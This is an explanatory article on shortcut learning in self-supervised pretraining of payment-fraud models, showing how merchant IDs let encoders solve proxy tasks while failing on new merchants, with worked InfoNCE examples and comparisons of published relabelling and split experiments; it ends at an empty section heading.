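# Shortcut learning in self-supervised proxy tasks: merchant codes and other features that fail on new data

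## What are proxy tasks, shortcuts and merchant codes?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task with a feature that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Much of the research on it concerns models that learn from human labels, such as image classifiers. It also affects self-supervised learning, in which both the questions and the answers come from the data. For example, engineers hide a field in a record and train a model to fill it in, or cut a sequence in two and train the model to match the pieces. Engineers don't need the answers to these proxy tasks, but they hope the model can only produce them by learning useful structure in the data. A shortcut lets the model produce the answers without learning that structure.

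For example, a bank would like a model that represents how people spend on their cards, because a sudden change in spending can be a sign of fraud. But each payment record contains a code that identifies the merchant, and a model can sometimes do well on its training task by recognising these codes. It then works as long as customers keep going to the same merchants, but does badly on novel merchants, which appear in no training record.

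### Pretraining and reuse

Self-supervised training usually has two stages. In the pretraining stage, engineers train a neural network called an encoder on a proxy task (also called a pretext task), which is any task whose answers come from the data without human labelling. The encoder turns a payment, or a customer's whole history, into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. In the adaptation stage, engineers discard the parts used only for the proxy task and reuse the encoder for the downstream task, which is the job they actually want done, such as fraud detection or credit scoring. They can freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its embeddings (probing), or keep training the encoder on labelled examples (fine-tuning).

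Researchers pretrain models on proxy tasks because labels are scarce. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories to pretrain on at the payments company Ant International. But the training set for one of the company's wallet businesses held only 732 positive examples, which were payments that turned out to be fraudulent or led to a chargeback (a reversal after the cardholder disputes the payment). Chargebacks can also arrive months after the payment.

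In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) pretrained an encoder for the bank Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million user records. They adapted it to six downstream tasks, either by probing or by updating 2–4% of its weights. Reusing one encoder reduces training, but a flaw from pretraining can affect all six tasks.

### What a payment record contains

Card networks exchange payment details in messages with standard numbered fields. The record below is invented, and its merchant name is a fictitious example from a Visa manual.

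| Field | Example value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 June 2026, 16:40 | When the customer paid |
| Card | XXXX | Which card paid, usually under a pseudonym |
| Amount | 63.28 USD | How much, and in which currency |
| Country | US | Where the merchant is |
| Merchant ID | 004417820936155 | Which merchant, as an arbitrary code |
| Merchant category code | 5542 | The type of business, here an automated fuel pump |
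| Description | BIG BRAND PETROL #322 | The merchant's name, as free text |
| Response code | 00 | The outcome, here an approval |

Three of these fields concern the merchant's identity, and they differ greatly in how much information they provide about a merchant that was not in the model's training data.

NIBSS's *Field Definition DE39*, a message specification from Nigeria's interbank settlement system, defines the merchant ID as a 15-character code identifying the party that accepts the card. In *ID2Pattern*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish identity fields of this kind from what they call semantic attributes, such as payment type or region. In Ant International's data, the number of distinct identity values kept growing as payments accumulated, while the number of semantic values levelled off. An identity value also has little meaning of its own, so two IDs that differ by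 one digit may belong to a petrol station and a dentist.

A model typically stores one learned vector for each ID in its training data, so a new merchant has no vector and needs a substitute. *TREASURE*, a model built at Visa (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), maps new and infrequent merchants to shared identifiers. This keeps the software running, but a shared identifier doesn't distinguish between the merchants assigned to it.

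The merchant category code (MCC) is a four-digit code for a type of business. For example, Fiserv's *Merchants Category Codes* lists 0742 for veterinary services. A new vet will get a code that the model has already been trained on with data from other vets, so the MCC is still informative for a new merchant. It is only a rough guide, though, because acquirers, the firms that process payments on a merchant's behalf, can categorise merchants differently, as Fiserv notes. Some codes also identify a single company, such as 3000 for United Airlines and 3169 for Riyadh Air, which Visa (2025) added in its *Merchant Data Standards Manual*. Such a code is effectively a merchant ID, and when it first comes into use, an existing model will not have been trained on it.

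The description falls between the two. Visa allows 25 characters for the merchant's name, requires the name that cardholders would recognise, and requires extra words where that name would mislead, so a car park called John's Farm has to appear as "John's Farm Parking". In "BIG BRAND PETROL #322", the word "petrol" means the same thing at a new station as at an old one, "Big Brand" helps if the training data includes other branches of the chain, and "#322" is as arbitrary as the merchant ID. How much of this a model can use depends on how it processes text. Ostroukhov and colleagues split descriptions into fragments of words, so that a new name can still contain familiar pieces, and keep each MCC whole.

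"Merchant code" is a loose term for any field that identifies a merchant. It normally means the merchant ID, the only one of the three fields whose value is meaningless for a new merchant.

### Three proxy tasks on a card history

**Masked prediction** hides some fields and trains the model to recover them from the rest. Ostroukhov and colleagues combine three kinds of masking, hiding single tokens (the small units into which they cut each record) with 15% probability, whole events with 10%, and all the values of a chosen field with 10%. The mixture matters because the model can almost infer the MCC of the petrol purchase from the word "petrol" in the description if only the MCC is missing, but has to use the customer's other activity if the whole event is missing.

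**Next-event prediction** trains a model to predict each of a card's payments from the ones before it. In the sample data of Yeh and colleagues, one card pays merchant C, then A, then C again, then B. From the first three payments, the model has to predict the fourth payment's merchant (B), amount ($1.26) and other attributes. It predicts the amount as a probability distribution instead of a single figure. Nubank and Featurespace have pretrained models on consumer transactions in a similar way, according to the survey of earlier work in *CADENCE* (2026).

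**Contrastive learning** trains the model to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, called negatives. In *Event sequence metric learning*, an early version of the CoLES method, Babaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020) cut several pieces out of each customer's history. Pieces from the same customer match, and pieces from different customers are negatives. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pieces together and pushes the others apart. In one experiment, a training batch held five pieces from each of 64 customers, so every piece had 4 matches and 315 negatives. Han and colleagues use a variant that uses time order, in which the encoder reads the older 60% of a history and its output has to match a 24-number summary of the rest.

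Contrastive matching trains an encoder to match two separate stretches of spending by the same customer. The task is meant to make the encoder capture the customer's habits, since habits persist, but the encoder might also match the stretches by a merchant ID that appears in both.

### The InfoNCE loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. The usual one for contrastive learning is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the form now common, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets out, the loss for one example is

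$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(u, v_0)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} \exp\left(s(u, v_i)/\tau\right)}
$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of one piece of data, such as the earlier part of a customer's history, $v_0$ is the embedding of its true match, and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the embeddings of $K$ negatives. The function $s$ measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, and smaller values make differences in similarity count for more. The 2018 version has no temperature and uses a different score. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true match among the $K+1$ candidates, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

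Suppose there are three negatives and $\tau = 0.2$, the value Han and colleagues use. If all four candidates look equally similar, the true match gets a probability of 25% and the loss is about 1.39. If the true match has a similarity of 0.9 and each negative 0.1, its probability rises to about 95% and the loss falls to about 0.05.

Nothing in the formula depends on why the true match scored higher. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the ideal score (the whole exponential term in the formula above) is proportional to how likely a candidate is given this particular context, divided by how likely it is in general. They also show that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two pieces, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. Anything the pieces have in common can therefore help lower the loss, whether or not the engineers intended it to.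 In their speech experiments, a simple classifier on the learned representation could tell which of 251 people was speaking with 97.4% accuracy, and which of 41 speech sounds they were making with 64.6%. Information about the speaker is useful for recognising speakers, but less clearly useful for transcribing what they say.

InfoNCE is also used outside contrastive matching. Visa's network has more than 150 million merchants, and scoring all of them at each prediction would take too much memory. Yeh and colleagues therefore use InfoNCE in next-event prediction, scoring the true next merchant's code against the codes of a random sample of other merchants.

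### Shortcuts, overfitting and leakage

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on test data that differ from it systematically. This standard definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020).

Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same placement very well. When the researchers move the shapes to other positions, its accuracy drops to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three also give the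 right answers on ordinary test pictures, so those pictures can't reveal which rule the network learned.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real case similar to the merchant problem. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions. A merchant ID can work like the metal token. If engineers test a payment model on customers they set aside at random, those customers shop at the same merchants as everyone else, so a model that relies on merchant IDs passes. Testing it on new merchants exposes the problem.

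Shortcut learning differs from overfitting in that an ordinary held-out test doesn't detect it. An overfitted model has learned details of individual training records, so it fails even on new data of the same kind, including the held-out data.

Leakage means that a model trains on information it will not have when it makes real predictions. The response code in the table above is a likely source of leakage, because the network produces it only after processing the payment. Yeh and colleagues therefore use such signals as prediction targets, never as inputs. A model meant to score payments before approval would get excellent test results if it were given the response code, but it would be useless in practice. A merchant ID is not leakage, because it is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, even for a new merchant. A check for leakage would therefore not flag it.

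The definition leaves some room for judgement. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Proxy tasks complicate this further because the task changes between pretraining and use. Han and colleagues apply the word "shortcut" to cues such as the number of payments in a history, which can pick out the right match but reveal little about how a customer uses cards and devices. Such a cue may keep working for new customers and merchants, but a model can use it to solve the proxy task without learning much that helps the fraud detector.

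### How to read the scores

Because fraud is rare, a model that never raises an alert is right almost every time, so plain accuracy is useless. Most of the payment results use two other measures.

*PR-AUC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all alert thresholds. Recall is the share of all fraud that a model flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. A model scores well if it ranks the few frauds near the top.

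*Recall at a fixed alert rate* is the share of all fraud found among the payments with the highest scores, say the top 0.5%. The alert rate is low because a bank can interrupt only a small share of payments. At 0.5%, a random ranking would catch about 0.5% of the fraud.

A low PR-AUC can still be good when positives are rare, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of positives in the data. On CCT, a public dataset of card transactions with 0.12% fraud in its test set, Zhao and colleagues' best model reaches a PR-AUC of 0.0607, about fifty times the score of a random ranking. PR-AUC is also more sensitive than ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. On credit scoring, Revolut's largest model improved PR-AUC by 130.2% over the bank's task-specific baseline, but ROC-AUC by only 12.4%.

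Two teams at the same company use the label "R@0.5%" differently. Han and colleagues use it for recall when the system flags 0.5% of all traffic, while Zhao and colleagues use it for recall when the system flags at most 0.5% of legitimate payments. Zhao and colleagues' measure with a fixed alert rate is T1, the recall within the top-scoring 1%.

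## How does a merchant code let a model skip learning behaviour?

A merchant ID can reveal the answer to two common kinds of proxy task. In contrastive learning, the same ID can appear in two pieces of one customer's history, and the model can use it to match them. In masked prediction, a visible ID can reveal a hidden field of the same payment.

Banks have reasons to use both contrastive and generative pretraining. Bazarova, Kovaleva and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transactions Representations for Information Management in Banks*, compared eight pretraining methods on 11 tasks. Contrastive methods did best on tasks about a customer's whole history, such as predicting who will repay a loan. Generative methods, which include masked prediction, did best on tasks about the present moment, such as predicting what kind of payment comes next. Sakhno, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *PyTorch-Lifestream*,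 offer both kinds in one open-source library.

### Matching the two halves of a history

Suppose a training batch contains the payment histories of four cardholders. Engineers split each history into an earlier and a later half, and the encoder turns each half into an embedding. Given one person's earlier half, the model has to pick the same person's later half from the four in the batch. Each cardholder has a favourite merchant that the other three never use.

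One solution uses only the favourite merchant's ID. The encoder gives each favourite its own direction in the embedding space, so the similarity is 1 between a person's two halves and 0 between halves from different people. Another solution represents how people spend, such as one cardholder's small payments on weekday mornings or another's big grocery shop every Saturday. Habits drift, and people share some of them, so suppose the similarity is 0.6 for the true half and 0.3 for each of the others.

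When the three negatives are all equally similar, the InfoNCE loss simplifies to

$$
\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + 3e^{-(s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{other}})/\tau}\right)
$$

At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is log(1 + 3e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00014, for an encoder that matches merchant IDs, and log(1 + 3e⁻³), or about 0.14, for one that matches habits. Both encoders pick the right half every time, but the loss from habits is about a thousand times higher. Training minimises this loss, and once an encoder matches the IDs, learning habits as well can hardly lower it further.

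Now suppose there are four new cardholders whose favourite merchants were all absent from the training data. The software gives every merchant it doesn't recognise the same "unknown" vector, so the ID-based encoder produces the same embedding for every half. The four candidates are therefore equally similar, the loss is log 4, and the model picks the right half one time in four, as it would by chance. The other encoder, which ignores IDs, does as well as before if the new cardholders' habits are as distinctive as the old ones'.

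| What the encoder uses | Known merchants | Novel merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant IDs | Loss 0.00014, accuracy 100% | Loss 1.39, accuracy 25% |
| Spending habits | Loss 0.14, accuracy 100% | Loss 0.14, accuracy 100% |

### CoLES and real shopping patterns

CoLES, a real training task of this form, matches pieces of customers' histories. Babaev and colleagues first called it MeLES, short for "metric learning for event sequences". The later version, *CoLES* (Babaev, Ovsov and colleagues, 2020), takes slices of random length from random points in each history.

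They justify the method by arguing that people's histories repeat themselves. To check this, they compared the mix of event types in slices that didn't overlap, and found that two slices from the same person were typically much more alike than slices from different people. This supports the idea that habits persist, but a recurring merchant ID also fits the assumption.

CoLES normally uses an older loss than InfoNCE, although the library from Sakhno and colleagues offers both. The shortcut works with the older loss too. That loss penalises a matching pair for any distance between the two embeddings, and a non-matching pair only if the distance is below a set margin. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is the cosine similarity, and the loss on a matching pair is half of that. With Babaev and colleagues' margin of 0.5, the ID-based encoder in the example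 would have a loss of zero, while the habit-based encoder would have a loss of 0.4 on each matching pair.

Babaev and colleagues did worry about a different shortcut. Random slices of one history can overlap, so an encoder might match them by the exact payments they share. The team tried slices that didn't overlap, but overlapping slices gave better results on all four downstream tasks in the comparison. Accuracy in predicting a customer's age group, for example, was 63.9% with overlapping slices and 61.9% without overlap. Even slices that don't overlap can share merchants, because people go back to the same shops.

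The CoLES team did not report that the method failed on new merchants. Their public card datasets could not have shown a failure caused by merchant IDs, because the records contain a transaction type or category code but no merchant ID. Their company's data on transfers between businesses included sender and receiver IDs, so an encoder could match two slices of a firm's history by the ID of a regular supplier. These IDs were not entirely arbitrary, because the first letters of each one encoded that firm's line of business and region. The team also suspected that a better score on the contrastive task doesn't always bring better downstream results. A shortcut would have that effect, but so could other things.

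Real shoppers are less loyal than the four cardholders. In the card data behind *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (2013), people in North America made about 13% of their visits to their most visited location, and people in Europe made 22%. That may still be enough to match slices from the same customer. Slices in one of the CoLES datasets averaged 90 payments, so at 13% a customer's top merchant would appear about 12 times in a slice. The 2013 study also found that shoppers kept changing their routes between stores in the short run, while their overall pattern of visits became very regular over longer periods. Two long stretches of such a shopper's payments would therefore be easy to match even though the next merchant would be hard to predict.

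The example also assumes that no two cardholders have the same favourite merchant, but thousands of people may use one supermarket. An encoder can still distinguish them by combining several merchants. According to *WebPII* (2026), a 2015 study by de Montjoye and colleagues found that the merchant and date of four purchases were enough to re-identify 90% of 1.1 million cardholders. A critical reply, *Supplementary Materials for "How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization"* (2015), disputes what this means for privacy and points out that the study measured uniqueness, or how many people had a combination of purchases that nobody else had. Uniqueness is what matters for matching histories. But the 90% figure also depends on dates, and the two halves of a history have no dates in common, so it is only indirect evidence that merchants alone could link them.

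### Filling in a hidden category

In masked prediction, a model can use the merchant ID to look up the answer. Suppose engineers hide a payment's category code but leave the merchant ID visible. If each merchant belongs to one category, a table with one entry per merchant is enough to recover the code.

Suppose there are 20 equally common categories. With no other information, the uncertainty about the hidden category is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the model uses the ID of a merchant in the table, the uncertainty falls to zero. A model that ignored the ID might use the amount, the time and the customer's earlier payments to narrow the choice to, say, five equally likely categories, which would leave about 2.3 bits.

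Once the model uses the ID, behaviour has nothing to add. In symbols, with $C$ for the category, $M$ for the merchant ID and $B$ for the customer's behaviour,

$$
0 \le I(C; B \mid M) \le H(C \mid M) = 0
$$

Here $H(C \mid M)$ is the uncertainty about the category that remains once the merchant is known, and $I(C; B \mid M)$ is how much of that uncertainty behaviour can remove.

The table has no entry for a new merchant, so the uncertainty returns to 4.3 bits and a guess is right 5% of the time. The model that learned from behaviour would still have 2.3 bits of uncertainty.

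Real data have more than 20 categories, and some are much more common than others. When Bazarova and colleagues tested how well embeddings predict the category of the next payment, they kept only the 100 most common codes. If those codes were equally common, the uncertainty about the next one would be 6.6 bits. The actual uncertainty is lower, because a model can do fairly well by guessing the most common codes.

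*Tabular Transformers for Modeling Multivariate Time Series* (Padhi, Schiff and colleagues, 2020) introduces TabBERT, a model trained on a task of this kind. The model receives ten consecutive payments at a time. Training hides 15% of the fields, and the model predicts each one from a fixed list of values for that field. So when a category code is hidden, the merchant's name is still visible in the same payment about 85% of the time.

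Padhi and colleagues print a sample of data that includes three payments at the restaurant chain Applebees, all with the city Brandon and the category code 5812. If the code is missing from one of them, the model can easily recover it in two ways. It can memorize that Applebees goes with 5812, which doesn't help with a restaurant it has never seen. Or it can copy the code from another payment at the same merchant, which can work even for a new restaurant if the model can tell that the two payments went to the same place.

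A model can also infer some fields from neighbouring ones in a way that still works on new data. The version of the dataset shown in *One Transformer for All Time Series* (2023) has columns for the merchant's city, state and zip code. A model can fill in the state from the zip code and learn little about how people spend, but this will keep working for new merchants because a zip code nearly always determines the state.

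The TabBERT card data come from a rule-based generator that produced 24 million payments by 20,000 simulated users. Simulated data can make the lookup cleaner than it would be in practice. *Synthesizing Credit Card Transactions* (2019), for instance, describes a simulator that assigns merchants a category code, such as 5814 for McDonald's, but real category codes are less consistent.

Pretraining helped Padhi and colleagues detect fraud in their simulated data. With the better of their two classifiers, it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.83 to 0.86. They did not report a failure on new merchants, and their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning behaviour and how much from learning facts about particular merchants.

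### What the model receives for a novel merchant

The effect of a new merchant depends on how the software represents its ID. Neural networks usually represent a categorical field with an embedding layer, a table that holds one learned vector for each value. *Towards a Foundation Purchasing Model* (Skalski, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) uses such a layer for the categorical fields of card payments. During training, each payment adjusts the vector for its own merchant, so a merchant that wasn't in the training data has no trained vector.

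| What the novel ID becomes | Matching two halves | Filling in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Its own row, which training never changed | May still work, because both halves contain the same random numbers | A guess |
| A row shared by all unknown merchants | Fails, because unknown merchants all look the same | The same guess for every unknown merchant |
| Another merchant's row, through hashing | May still work, because both halves contain the same row | The other merchant's category |

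If engineers set aside spare rows for future merchants, those rows are untrained and still contain their initial random numbers, which carry no information about the merchants.

The shared row is the usual solution when each known merchant has its own row. If engineers also assign infrequent merchants to it, as in Visa's TREASURE, training adjusts it to suit a typical infrequent merchant. If every merchant in the training data has its own row, no training payment uses the shared row, so it stays as random as a spare row.

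Hashing applies a fixed formula to the ID, so every ID gets a code without a list. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested at Ant International, the formula picks one of 32 slots in each of four positions, which allows about a million different codes. A network with 150 million merchants, roughly the size of Visa's, would average about 143 merchants per code. Even if no known merchant has the same code as a new merchant, many share some of its slots, so the model treats the new merchant as a blend of unrelated businesses.

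This can be worse than having no information. Suppose the model puts 99% probability on the category of the merchant whose row it is using, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 19 categories. It will be right by chance one time in 20. Its average loss is then about 10.3 bits, more than twice the 4.3 bits it would get by giving all 20 categories equal probability.

Hashing can conceal the problem in the matching task, because the proxy-task score can stay high on new merchants even if the embeddings are no longer useful. Both halves of a customer's history contain the same new merchant ID, which hashes to a row already used by an unrelated merchant. The encoder can still match the halves unless another customer's favourite merchant uses that row too. But the customer's embedding now resembles those of people who shop at the unrelated merchant, and a fraud detector that uses it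 may treat the customer as one of them.

Recommender systems and other models that assign an ID to each item have a similar difficulty, called the cold-start problem. Nubank's *defining an interface between transaction data and foundation models* cites this problem as one reason not to assign a separate ID to each distinct transaction.

### When the shortcut leads to failure

A model can use merchant IDs without causing trouble. The failure in these examples occurs and surprises the engineers only when four conditions hold at the same time.

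1. The code nearly determines the answer. A merchant ID usually settles the category, and it may settle the amount if the merchant sells only a fixed-price subscription. It says much less about the amount of a supermarket bill, so a model that has to predict that amount still has a reason to learn about the customer. In the matching task, the condition fails if everyone in the batch uses the same few shops.

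2. Looking up the code is easy. An embedding layer already has a place to store facts about each merchant, and a merchant with thousands of payments gives training plenty of chances to fill it in. To represent a Saturday grocery habit, by contrast, the encoder has to combine categories, amounts and times from many payments. Training tends to favour the easier rule. A merchant that appears only once or twice is harder to memorise.

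3. The validation data contain the same merchants as the training data. Babaev and colleagues set aside 10% of the people with labels for testing, but no merchants. Zhao and colleagues split their data by date and not by entity, so established merchants can appear on both sides of the split. A split by date does let in some new merchants, but an average can hide them. If 2% of validation payments are at novel merchants, and the lookup leaves 4.3 bits of uncertainty on those and none on the rest, the average is only 0.09 bits.

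4. The model meets many new merchants in use. This can happen gradually as businesses open, or all at once when a bank enters another country. Zhao and colleagues measured large losses in models with hashed IDs after replacing the IDs in the test data with unseen values. But a new country doesn't have to cause a failure. Skalski and colleagues pretrained a model on 5.1 billion payments from 180 European banks and tested it on three banks in a country where none of the 180 operated. Its embeddings still improved fraud detection. The model had learned to give related merchant categories similar embeddings, which can carry over to new shops.

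## What happens to payment models when identifiers are new?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who replaced the identifiers in their test data with values the models had never seen. A fraud model with hashed IDs then lost more than two fifths of its recall among the highest-scoring payments. Two other experiments seem to point the other way, but neither tested merchants known to be new. In one, merchant and location fields made a fraud detector far better, and in the other, a pretrained model worked well at banks in a new country.

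### The relabelling test

Suppose a customer paid merchant 417, then merchant 902, then 417 again. The relabelling test replaces each merchant's code with one that does not appear in the training data. If 417 becomes 731 and 902 becomes 588, the history becomes 731, 588, 731. It still shows that the first and third payments went to the same merchant, but the model has learned nothing about either new code.

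Zhao and colleagues draw a random one-to-one mapping for each identity field and apply it to both the customer's history and the payment being scored. They leave the amounts, the order of events, the ordinary categories and the fraud labels as they were, and they don't retrain the model. If $\pi$ is the mapping and $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the merchants in two payments, then

$$
\pi(x_j) = \pi(x_k) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad x_j = x_k
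$$

A rule such as "this customer has never paid this merchant before" therefore gives the same answer after relabelling, while a rule such as "merchant 417 has had a lot of fraud" stops working. Since relabelling changes nothing else in the data, any fall in performance must come from the model's reliance on particular values.

### Results on Ant International's payments

The company's data contained more than 100 million payment sequences from March to June, and the test period came after the training period. Zhao and colleagues started from the production model, which uses payment attributes and amounts but no identity fields, and added nine identity fields as hashed IDs. For confidentiality, they report only percentage changes relative to the production model.

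| Model | ROC-AUC | Recall in the top 1% | Extra chargebacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed IDs, original test data | −5.87% | −11.91% | −8.07% |
| Hashed IDs, relabelled test data | −8.00% | −50.53% | −46.96% |
| IDs encoded by recurrence, original or relabelled | +1.11% | +6.96% | +6.09% |

The last column counts chargebacks on payments that the existing risk system had neither rejected nor challenged. The last row shows results for an encoding that records only when each identifier recurs in a history, so relabelling the identifiers can't affect it.

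To see what the recall figures mean, suppose the production model places 500 of every 1,000 frauds in its top 1%. The model with hashed IDs would then place about 440 there, and after relabelling about 247. Zhao and colleagues describe this second step as a further fall of 43.8%, because they measure it from the hashed model's own starting point:

$$
1 - \frac{1 - 0.5053}{1 - 0.1191} = 1 - \frac{0.4947}{0.8809} \approx 0.438
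$$

The relabelled model does much worse than the production model, which has no identifiers. The new IDs are therefore misleading, as expected, because hashing builds their codes from slots that other identifiers already use.

ROC-AUC falls by only about 2.3% from the original to the relabelled data, because most of the pairs it compares are far from the top of the ranking. A team that monitored only ROC-AUC could overlook the loss of nearly half the frauds it would otherwise have caught in the top 1%.

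Hashed IDs also hurt the model before any relabelling. New identifiers keep appearing in the company's data, so the later test period probably contained some, but hash collisions or overfitting could also explain part of the 11.91% loss. In July and August, the team scored live payments with all the models without letting the scores affect any decisions. The models ranked in the same order as before, with hashed IDs last.

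The 43.8% fall came from relabelling nine fields together: the seller, card, device, IP address, billing email, account email, and the shipping phone number, contact name and postal code. Zhao and colleagues did not report the effect of changing only the seller. If the model relied mostly on cards and devices, new merchants alone might do much less damage.

### Card payments and online shopping

Two public datasets come closer to isolating the merchant. In CCT, the card dataset, the identity fields are the merchant's name and city. In Taobao, which records activity on a Chinese shopping site, they are the item and its category, and the task is to predict whether an event is a purchase. Zhao and colleagues trained five models with hashed identity fields on each dataset, then relabelled between 0% and 100% of the distinct values in those fields.

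With a quarter of the values relabelled, the five models lost 53.4% to 87.9% of their PR-AUC on CCT, but 4.7% to 7.4% on Taobao.

Renaming a quarter of the merchants is enough to affect almost every customer. If a history contains 20 different merchants and each has a 25% chance of a new name, the chance that none of them changes is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When fraud is this rare, changing a small share of the scores can also lower PR-AUC substantially. A million payments with CCT's fraud rate of 0.12% contain 1,200 frauds. If a model has to flag 40,000 payments to catch them all, its precision is 3%. If relabelling pushed another 40,000 legitimate payments above the alert threshold, precision would halve, even if the scores of the other 96% of payments hardly changed.

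These losses probably cancel any benefit of having the identifiers. After a 53.4% loss, a model does as well as a version without merchant names and cities only if those fields had first multiplied its score by more than 2.1. After an 87.9% loss, the required multiple is more than 8. Without identity fields, the same five designs scored between 0.0228 and 0.0487 on CCT. A version of Zhao and colleagues' model with hashed IDs scored 0.0338, well within that range.

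Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the tasks. They argue that fraud in CCT depends more on whether the merchant and city are familiar, whereas a purchase on Taobao often follows repeated visits to the same item. That can't be the whole explanation, because relabelling doesn't change whether a customer has used a merchant before. The models must have inferred familiarity largely from the value itself, for example by learning which merchants are popular, rather than from the customer's history.

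Some models partly recovered on CCT when the relabelling reached 100%, most notably HSTU, a model first developed for recommendations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to there being no memorised identities left to conflict with the new ones. When a quarter of the merchants are renamed, a payment at one of them can look like a sudden departure from a run of recognisable merchants, as fraud can. When all of them are renamed, every payment looks equally strange, and the ranking depends more on the other fields. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from others. Still, the recovery means that a test with every identifier replaced can understate the harm from a mixture of old and new merchants, which is what a bank would normally see.

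### A large gain from merchant and location fields

*CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for merchant identifiers. Its encoder turns a single payment into an embedding of 16 numbers. In training, the encoder receives two copies of each payment, each with about a fifth of the field groups hidden, and has to match the copies using InfoNCE and reconstruct the fields. The merchant's name stays visible in both copies about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so it can help with the matching. The team allows this deliberately because they want the embedding to preserve the merchant's identity.

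They froze the encoder and trained boosted decision trees, a standard classifier for tables, to detect fraud from its embeddings. The PR-AUC scores below are for two million payments from the TabFormer dataset, where a random ranking would score about 0.0013.

| What the fraud classifier received | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| No high-cardinality fields | 0.022 |
| All fields, with each high-cardinality value replaced by its frequency | 0.411 |
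| CARTA's embedding | 0.508 |
| All fields, in a classifier called CatBoost | 0.711 |

The first classifier lacked the merchant's city, state, postcode and category code as well as its name, so the step from 0.022 to 0.508 is not due to the name alone. Categories and locations also apply to new merchants, so some of the gain might carry over to them.

Much of the gain might not carry over to new merchants. It was large even when the classifier received only the frequency of each value. Many of the 1,397 merchant names have a nearly unique frequency, so a decision tree may be able to use the frequency as a substitute ID. CatBoost, which did best, represents a category partly by the fraud rate among training payments that share it. Chandrahas and colleagues note that fraud in this dataset is concentrated at certain merchants. A classifier that has learned which merchants these are can therefore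 do very well, as long as the same merchants appear again.

The merchants in Chandrahas and colleagues' test set also appeared in the training data. They merged all merchants with fewer than 100 payments into one "other" group, then split the payments at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. For a named merchant with 100 payments, the chance that all of them fell in the test set is 0.3¹⁰⁰, effectively zero. They also trained the encoder on all the payments, including those in the test set, but without the fraud labels.

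The paper acknowledges that its embeddings can leak information about merchants that appear on both sides of the split, and that their advantage is likely to be smallest for new merchants, which can be the riskiest. Every new merchant gets the same "unknown" vector that the encoder uses for a hidden field, so the model treats it like a merchant whose name is missing.

The team also tested its method on another dataset, IEEE-CIS, split by date. The embedding kept its advantage over raw features in a simple linear classifier, with a PR-AUC of 0.240 against 0.180. But the fields used include no high-cardinality identifiers, so this test can't show what happens to knowledge about merchants.

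### One synthetic dataset, two ways of splitting it

CCT and TabFormer are almost certainly the same synthetic data. Both teams cite Padhi and colleagues as the source, and the fraud rates are nearly equal, at 0.12% in Zhao and colleagues' test set and 0.13% in Chandrahas and colleagues' sample. Zhao and colleagues' test set contains 3,656,690 payments and covers about 15% of the timeline, which implies roughly 24.4 million payments in all, close to the 24 million that Padhi and colleagues generated. But Zhao and colleagues list 6,139 payment histories, while Padhi and colleagues describe 20,000 users. The teams may have used different releases or counted users differently.

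Zhao and colleagues split the data by time, using the first 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. Chandrahas and colleagues split randomly, which mixes all periods together, and the two groups' scores are very different.

| Split | Without merchant names and cities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| By time (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.0158, CatBoost | 0.0338, hashed IDs |
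| At random (Chandrahas and colleagues) | 0.022, boosted trees | 0.508, CARTA; 0.711, CatBoost |

When the classifiers aren't given the merchant's name or city, a random split and a split by time give similar scores. When those features are included, the random split gives a score at least 15 times as high. This suggests that knowledge about particular merchants helps a great deal with payments from the same period and much less with later ones. For example, fraud in the synthetic data might come in bursts at one merchant. A random split would put part of each burst in the training set, while a split by time would not.

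The table is only suggestive, because the teams' setups also differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues' models score a payment together with up to 512 earlier events, while CARTA uses one payment at a time. The hashed network is a different kind of model from CatBoost, and the fields and training samples differ too. Neither team trained one model with merchant fields and tested it on both splits, which would settle the question.

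Chandrahas and colleagues found that merchant and location fields are very useful when the merchants are familiar. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can depend so heavily on the exact values that it fails when they change. Both findings can be true of the same model. Neither split tests a model on new merchants.

### Banks in another country

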